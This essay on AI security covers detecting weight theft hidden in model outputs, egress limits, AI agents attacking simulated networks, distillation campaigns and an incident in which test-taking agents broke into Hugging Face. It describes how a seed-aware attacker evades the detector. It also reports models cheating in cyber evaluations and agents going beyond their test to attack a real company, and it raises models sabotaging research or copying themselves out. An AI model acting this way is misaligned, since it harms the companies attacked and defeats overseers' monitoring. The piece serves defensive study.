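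Checking takes fairly little computing power. The second computer already has the whole answer and can process it in one pass, which is typically at least three times as efficient as writing it. It also needs to check only a sample. If the service sends 500 million messages a day and 1% carry stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 gives a sample of 100,000, which should contain about 1,000 of the bad ones. The same checks also reveal ordinary software faults, so a company may have reason to run them even if it thinks theft unlikely.

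The 200-day estimate depends on several assumptions. The thief must not have tampered with the checking server or the records, even though he controls the computers next to them. He must not be able to predict which answers the company will check, and every outgoing message must belong to a real question. He must also have no other way to get the weights out, such as an employee's laptop or a stolen drive. For this reason, Rinberg and colleagues describe the scheme as one layer of a larger defence. The models they tested are also far smaller than the ones most worth stealing.

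### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker can change each answer so little that no single one looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried to detect this by adding up evidence across many answers in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper.

Counting answers that contain a mismatch is nearly useless, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. The new detector also accounts for how hard each mismatch is to explain by rounding. It first estimates from trusted traffic how often honest answers contain each kind of mismatch, and then keeps a running score.

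Suppose 10% of honest answers contain an unusual mismatch. The score starts at 1, and the detector multiplies it by 4 after an answer with an unusual mismatch and by ⅔ after any other answer. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × ⅔ = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a thief's changes raise the share of unusual answers to 40%, the score typically grows by about 36% with each answer and reaches 200 after about 17 answers.

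The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of reaching 200, however long the company watches. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they have misjudged the honest rate, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. Their actual detector averages seven such scores and adjusts the multipliers as it runs.

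They tested it on four models against two kinds of simulated attacker. The weaker one did not know the seed. The stronger one did, and could make his changes look more like rounding. He also sent hidden data at three different rates. The table shows the share of test runs in which the detector raised the alarm within 250 answers:

| Model | Attacker without the seed | With the seed, slowest rate | With the seed, middle rate | With the seed, fastest rate |
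|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

It typically caught the weaker attacker after 6 to 14 answers, and it never raised a false alarm. But it almost completely missed the stronger attacker on the last two models. Honest copies of those two disagree three or four times as often as copies of the others, which makes theft harder to distinguish from noise. Both use a design called *mixture of experts*, in which only part of the model works on each token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that this design magnifies small rounding differences, but, as they point out, four models are too few to show it.

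A company should probably plan for the stronger attacker, because a thief who has taken over the server may well be able to read the seed. The company could try to keep the seed on a separate machine. It could also reduce the noise by having the server settle close choices with a fixed rule, as Rinberg and colleagues suggest.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also compared their detector with one based on the earlier paper by Rinberg and colleagues. That detector raised the alarm at the first token in the paper's most serious category. It missed every attack by the weaker attacker and raised false alarms in nearly all the honest runs. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed that rule, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, but it shows how much depends on how a company combines the results.

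The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 1,000 honest test runs for each model reused the same 250 answers in different combinations. The computers also handled one question at a time, whereas a busy service handles many together, which often causes rounding differences. The 1% guarantee holds only while the questions, model, hardware and software resemble those used to train the detector. In a public service all of these change often, and the operator would have to retrain the detector each time on traffic known to be honest.

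The leaks that the detector missed were also very slow. The stronger attacker never hid more than 0.05 bits per token. If a service sends 250 billion tokens a day (roughly 1,000 gigabytes of text), a thief who hid 0.03 bits in each token would need nearly three years to copy a one-terabyte model, which would probably be obsolete by then.

### Secrets too small to slow down

The same leak would carry a one-page document out in less than a second. An egress limit protects a file only in proportion to its size, as these times at 5 gigabytes a day show:

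| What the thief wants | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 200 days |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter | 250 gigabytes | 50 days |
| A smaller model | 50 gigabytes | 10 days |
| Research code | 100 megabytes | 29 minutes |
| A one-page description of a method | 3 kilobytes | A twentieth of a second |

The last two rows matter because *algorithmic insights*, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, can be worth as much as a model. RAND reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain each year. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model they build afterwards. But using the method requires chips, data and skilled engineers, and other people may soon discover it independently.

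RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect, so it recommends *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing information so that few people know the whole of any important method and few computers store it.

RAND sets out five levels of protection for insights, parallel to those for weights. The first two are ordinary good practice, and many leading companies may already follow them. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme to detect disloyal staff. The top two might require shielded offices for separate teams, vetting as strict as a government's, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. RAND expects these levels to reduce productivity more than the equivalent protection for weights, since the secrets are in people's heads and conversations. A company may do better to accept that many of its methods will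 eventually leak and concentrate on developing the next ones.

### Staff and suppliers

Twenty experts advised RAND on its list of 44 ways an insight might leak. They rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. Many of these leaks involve no disloyalty, because people talk about their work at conferences and parties.

Someone trusted with the weights can do more damage, since a network limit does not stop him from carrying out a drive in his bag. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to approve any critical operation on the weights. Only staff with the highest clearance could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and always in pairs. The rooms would have no windows or wireless devices, and guards would have to respond to an alarm within 5 to 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the secrets inside. The encrypted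 drives that carry large files between enclaves need particular care, because they are an authorised way round the network limit.

A private company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can. A state with years to prepare could try to place someone in the company long before that person had access to anything valuable. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting could ever be enough against the attacker they assume, and think governments may have to help.

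The company also has to trust people it never meets, including those who make its chips. Someone who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every protection the chip is meant to provide. The draft calls for inspections of critical hardware, and for two encryption devices in series, from different makers, on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It also calls for AI chips that keep the weights encrypted except while computing with them, and that block access even from the computer they are plugged into. Current commercial chips do not fully meet these requirements, and new security features take years to develop.

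Data also has to enter the isolated network, and some of it may be designed to corrupt the models trained on it. The draft requires the company to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it before letting it in. The draft acknowledges that even the best screening available would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

The models could become another kind of insider. Thiergart and colleagues include the risk that a model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. They have not yet written measures specifically for this risk, but the hardware limit would slow a model copying itself out as much as it would slow a human thief. The limit would not stop either from misusing the model inside the enclave, and it does not prevent distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

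### The cost of isolation

Researchers normally write a few lines of code, run them and revise them immediately. The draft forbids this inside a weight enclave, where the company has to test and sign all code before it runs. Researchers could still experiment quickly elsewhere on the isolated network, but not with direct access to the most sensitive weights. Research into how the models with those weights work internally would be particularly slow, because it requires that access.

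A company that accepted these restrictions while its rivals did not might fall behind. This may be why the SL5 group wants companies to be able to switch to the standard quickly, but does not ask them to follow it now. Waiting saves money and time, but the company has to recognise when to switch. If it waits until its model is clearly valuable enough to attract a state, the state may steal the weights during the six months of preparation.

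### Whether anyone has stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, reports no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. A company may never notice a theft, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. A state that stole a model would probably use it in secret. If each theft independently had a 25% chance of becoming public, there would be a 24% chance that none of five thefts had become known.

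Companies therefore cannot judge their defences by how many thefts they have heard of. They can learn more from an unannounced test in which trusted people try to take a harmless file as large as the model weights. The American government's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, already calls for regular tests of this kind. Such a test would directly measure how long the defences delay a thief and how likely they are to detect one, but only for the methods the testers try.

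## Public AI services and automated attackers

An egress limit can stop a thief from copying a model's weights, but a company that sells access to the model has to let strangers send in questions and files and get answers back. Attackers use the same interface as customers and mostly look like them.

Many of these attackers are now programs. An *AI agent* is a model that works through a long task by itself, for example by running commands on a computer and using the results to decide what to do next. Disease, hunger and low morale do not wear agents down, and their operator can start as many more as he can pay to run. Attrition therefore has to wear down the operator, who pays for every attempt, uses up accounts and tools, and risks revealing himself.

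### Many tries and many obstacles

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. All *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attack with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of working will succeed at least once about 63% of the time if the attacker tries it 1,000 times, and about 95% of the time if they try it 3,000 times. A program may be able to make that many attempts in an afternoon, far more than a burglar would make before giving up.

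Repeated attempts help an attacker only if each one brings a new chance of success. If a lock has no fault, the millionth attempt will fail just as the first did. A defender therefore gains much more by removing a fault completely than by making it harder to trigger.

Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice the attacker. Suppose the service has a 1% chance of spotting him and closing his account after each failure. He then has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before he loses the account, however many tries he had planned. But detection helps little if new accounts are easy to get, because with ten accounts his chance is back up to about 61%.

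An attack on a company's network usually has to get past many obstacles in turn. If the attacker passes each of *k* obstacles with probability *p*, he passes all of them with probability

*p*ᵏ

An attacker with a 95% chance of passing each of 32 obstacles gets past all of them about 19% of the time. Raising the chance at each obstacle to 99% increases that to about 72%. A small improvement at each step can therefore make an attacker far more dangerous, which may be why AI systems went so quickly from failing at long attacks to completing them.

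Real obstacles are rarely equally hard. An attacker with a 99.5% chance of passing each of 31 easy obstacles and a 20% chance of passing one hard obstacle has about a 17% chance of passing them all. Adding another easy obstacle hardly changes this, but adding a second hard one cuts it to about 3%. A defender with a limited budget should usually spend it on a few hard obstacles.

### The 32-step test

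The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network to measure how much of an attack an AI agent can complete by itself. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which lets anyone download the model's weights.

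| Model | Month reported (2026) | Attempts that finished | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By August, four publicly released closed models had finished the test, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best two finished it in six and seven out of ten attempts, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

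Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% could easily finish three times in one set of ten and six times in the next. The newer Mythos Preview probably did improve, though, because it also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version never completed that network. The results also call for caution because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

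The results also depend on how much computing each attempt may use, which AISI measures in tokens and capped at 100 million. No model finished with a budget below 30 million, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On AISI's shorter tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the best models reliably complete work that takes an expert about 14 hours, up from about 2.

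More computing brings diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If one doubling raises an attacker's success rate from 40% to 45%, reaching 55% takes two more doublings, or eight times the original budget. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, however, so a defender cannot count on today's rate of return lasting.

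The network had no security staff or defensive software in any of these tests, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. The obstacles were like a minefield not covered by guns, which soldiers regard as little more than a delay. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that the test cannot show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

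Even modest monitoring could make a large difference, because an agent's chances of staying hidden at each step multiply, just as its chances of passing each obstacle in a chain do. Suppose an agent never fails a step, but each step has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. It has about a 19% chance of completing 32 steps unnoticed. With a 2% chance of an alarm per step, that rises to about half. Someone must still respond to the alarm before the agent finishes, and agents can work quickly.

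AISI said in May that it planned to add active defenders, but it has not yet announced any results from such a test on its blog. The closest evidence comes from Irregular, a security company that has worked with AISI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model scored 52% on exercises in evading detection, and the older one scored 51%. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

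This fits only loosely with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which warns that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Both statements can be true if "well-protected" covers a wide range and Irregular's hardest targets are at the top of it. For a defender, the more useful finding is probably that the model improved at breaking in but hardly at all at staying hidden.

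### What an attempt still costs

A full attempt at the 32-step test is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

A better measure for the defender is the *cost per success*, which Irregular defines as the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $85 an attempt, the cost per success is about $283 if three in ten attempts succeed and $85,000 if one in a thousand does. Instead of raising the attacker's monthly cost, as in the break-even calculation for a siege, the defender here wants each success to cost more than the asset is worth to the attacker. He can do this by making success rarer, even if each attempt stays cheap.

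The defender's cost of handling each attempt also matters. If an employee spends $50 worth of time checking the alert from a $1.19 attempt, the cost-exchange ratio is about 0.02, and an attacker could exhaust the security team by making many attempts. If software can dismiss most false alarms for ten cents each, the ratio rises to about 12. Automated checking may therefore matter as much to a public service as cheap interceptors do to a city facing drones.

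Attackers also lose exploits and accounts, which are harder to replace than computing time. An *exploit* is a working method of taking advantage of a software flaw, and it loses most of its value once a defender sees it in use and repairs the flaw. An attacker who relies on a model hosted by a company needs accounts, and the company can monitor and ban him. These controls don't work for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw a copy or monitor someone who runs it on his own computers. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are now four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks.

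Exposure is probably the most serious consequence for an attacker with something to lose. A state may not want its rivals to know what it can do, and a company may face lawsuits or lose customers. Exposure matters much less to a criminal in a country that will not prosecute him.

Decoys are among the few defences that make persistence a disadvantage for an agent. A decoy is a file, account or machine that looks valuable but has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it reveals an intruder. If one in five of the attractive files on a network is a decoy, an agent that cannot tell them apart and opens ten at random has only about an 11% chance of avoiding every decoy (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). Decoys can also waste the agent's computing budget. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success starts to rise beyond a certain budget, which they attribute to extra computing being spent on attempts that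 have already made a fatal mistake or followed a useless lead. A good decoy should create more of these attempts, although a capable agent may learn to recognise it.

### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can distil a model without breaking into anything, because he uses the answers the service is meant to provide. Distillation is a common technique, which AI companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic says that the campaigns it disclosed in 2026 crossed that line because they used fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

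Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation attacks in February. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic told two American senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba's Qwen team. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* summarises further accusations from September. All the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

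| Accused | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 5,380 | Over 23 million | About 4,300 |

The last column shows why a *rate limit*, a cap on how many questions an account may ask in a given time, does not stop this. The accounts linked to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day. Moonshot's averaged about 46, if those 5,380 accounts carried all of its traffic. A programmer using Claude at work could easily ask as many questions. A limit low enough to hinder the copying would also drive away some of the company's best customers.

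Account creation is the chokepoint in this kind of defence. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $5 and lasts for 1,150 exchanges. An attacker then needs about 25,000 accounts, costing $125,000, to collect 28.8 million exchanges. If the defending company closes each account after 100 exchanges, the attacker needs 288,000 accounts, costing $1.44 million. If stricter identity checks also raise the price of an account to $50, the total rises to $14.4 million. A large company running the attack could still pay that, but it might struggle to find 288,000 believable identities.

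Screening for fraudulent accounts also burdens honest customers. If a service has ten million honest customers, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them will flag 100,000 in order to find 25,000 fraudulent accounts. At 0.1% it wrongly flags 10,000, which is more tolerable if those customers can quickly prove who they are.

Anthropic described several responses to the distillation campaigns it disclosed in February. They include software to detect distillation in its traffic, behavioural "fingerprints" that link accounts under common control, stricter checks on new accounts, changes to the product and the models, and sharing what it learns with other AI companies. These measures evidently did not deter further attempts, because both later campaigns were larger. Better detection may account for some of the increase, and Anthropic says it disrupted the schemes it found.

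The September report also describes a method that would be particularly hard to filter out because the questions come from real customers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, passed off the answers as its own, and used them for training. It relayed nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic also alleges that another company, SenseTime, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, in which case it would not have needed to query Claude itself.

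Withdrawing public access to an AI service stops attackers from using it, but also takes it away from everyone else. Kundu reports that in June the American government restricted two of Anthropic's strongest models over fears that China could use them, and that Anthropic then disabled public access to both worldwide. No company could withdraw its models every time a rival opened some accounts.

It is hard to tell how much the copying achieved. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, during the campaign that Anthropic describes. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 never took full control of a target program in 41 tries, while the most capable models did so in about 20 of 41. So Moonshot had not caught up with the leaders in that field, despite the copying. But Kimi K3 might have been weaker still without Claude's answers, and the tests don't show how much the copying helped with ordinary programming,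 which Anthropic says the copiers mostly wanted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data, so it has to accept files from strangers. Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents used a malicious dataset to get into the system that processes these files, then moved into several of the company's internal computer clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion carried out entirely by an autonomous system. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) calls it one of the first documented cases of its kind. Five months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) had described criminals and state-linked groups using AI to assist their attacks.

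The company noticed the attack because it already used a language model to sort through its security alerts. The system connected several weak signals, none of which revealed the attack by itself, much as the detectors for stolen weights add up evidence across many answers.

Investigators then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, or about one every ten seconds if the attack lasted 48 hours. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

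Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with leading models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator studying an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from going to another company. It now advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. Open-weight models give defenders an advantage here, although attackers can use them too.

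Hugging Face closed the route the attackers had used, removed them from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and cancelled the exposed credentials. As a precaution, it began replacing other credentials, though it had no evidence that the agents had taken them. It reported the attack to the police and brought in outside specialists.

Afterwards the company tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. The change to alerts suggests that the response was too slow over the weekend, though the company does not say so. At one action every ten seconds, an hour's delay would have given the agents time for about 350 more actions.

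The agents reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and data, and it checked its published software and found it clean. It reported this on 16 July, days after the attack, when it was still working out whether customers' data had leaked. On that evidence, the defence failed to keep the attackers out but stopped them from doing much worse.

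Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. On 20 July OpenAI found that they were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had been taking a test of hacking skills and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly been trying to find out how the test scored them.

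Deterrence would not have stopped the agents, because they had no government to threaten and no money of their own to lose, and nobody had ordered them to attack this company. OpenAI had a great deal to lose from the attack, but did not know it was happening. The defences that worked, such as noticing the intrusion and cancelling the credentials, did not depend on the attacker's motives.

### Who gains when both sides find more flaws

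AI that can find flaws in software helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that greater investment by both sides may favour attack at first and defence later. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where defenders leave gaps in a long border until their army is large enough to hold all of it.

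For software, the argument is roughly that attackers and defenders search for the same limited set of flaws in a program, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found and repaired it. When neither side searches much, the attacker seldom finds anything. As both search harder, the attacker finds more flaws, and the defender still misses many of them. With enough searching, the defender finds nearly all of the flaws, and the attacker has few left to use.

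A simple model shows the rise and fall. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *q*. The probability that only the attacker finds a particular flaw is *q*(1 − *q*), so the probability that he has at least one such flaw is 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))¹⁰. The last column of the table assumes that the defender repairs only 80% of the flaws he finds before an attacker can use them.

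| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker has a usable flaw | The same, with 80% repaired in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

The promised shift towards defence depends on repair at least as much as on discovery. Better searching eventually makes the defender almost safe if he repairs everything he finds, but it hardly helps him if he leaves a fifth of it unrepaired.

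Evidence from 2026 gives some support to the premise that attackers and defenders can find the same flaws. AISI wrote in May that defenders had reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, and the same models also do best in its simulated attacks. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers later used leading models to look for misconfigurations in its own cloud systems.

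It is less clear that defenders are repairing flaws fast enough. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* still advises companies to patch the flaws they already know about and to expect more persistent attackers. A company that runs its own service can repair it once for all its users, but software on millions of other people's machines stays vulnerable on each machine until its owner installs the update, and some owners never do.

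The number of flaws may not stay limited either, because programmers keep writing new code, increasingly with the help of AI, and each addition can bring new flaws. The shift to defence would then happen only if defenders found flaws faster than programmers created them. A company could improve its chances by having a model search every change before release, when no attacker has seen it.

Equal investment is also a doubtful premise. Defenders have a head start if AI companies give them the strongest models first, and the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up is long enough to repair a good deal. Hugging Face's trouble with hosted models shows that attackers can have the advantage instead. Models are also less able to handle the whole job of defending than of attacking. A benchmark by the security vendor Simbian, which SecurityBrief describes, found that current models fall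 well short of defending a network by themselves. Simbian has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but staff at Hugging Face also had to direct their AI tools and change tools when the first ones failed.

The evidence for weakly defended networks looks like the rising part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, since within months models went from failing the 32-step test to completing it in most attempts. Irregular's failure to break into fully hardened targets may reflect the later part of the curve, but one test on a handful of targets is not enough to establish that. British officials have begun trying the models on real government systems, partly because simulated networks give only a limited picture, as DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) points out.

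Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument is little reassurance against distillation, however much both sides invest. An attacker who distills a model uses the service as its owner intended, so the defender has no flaw to find before the attacker does.
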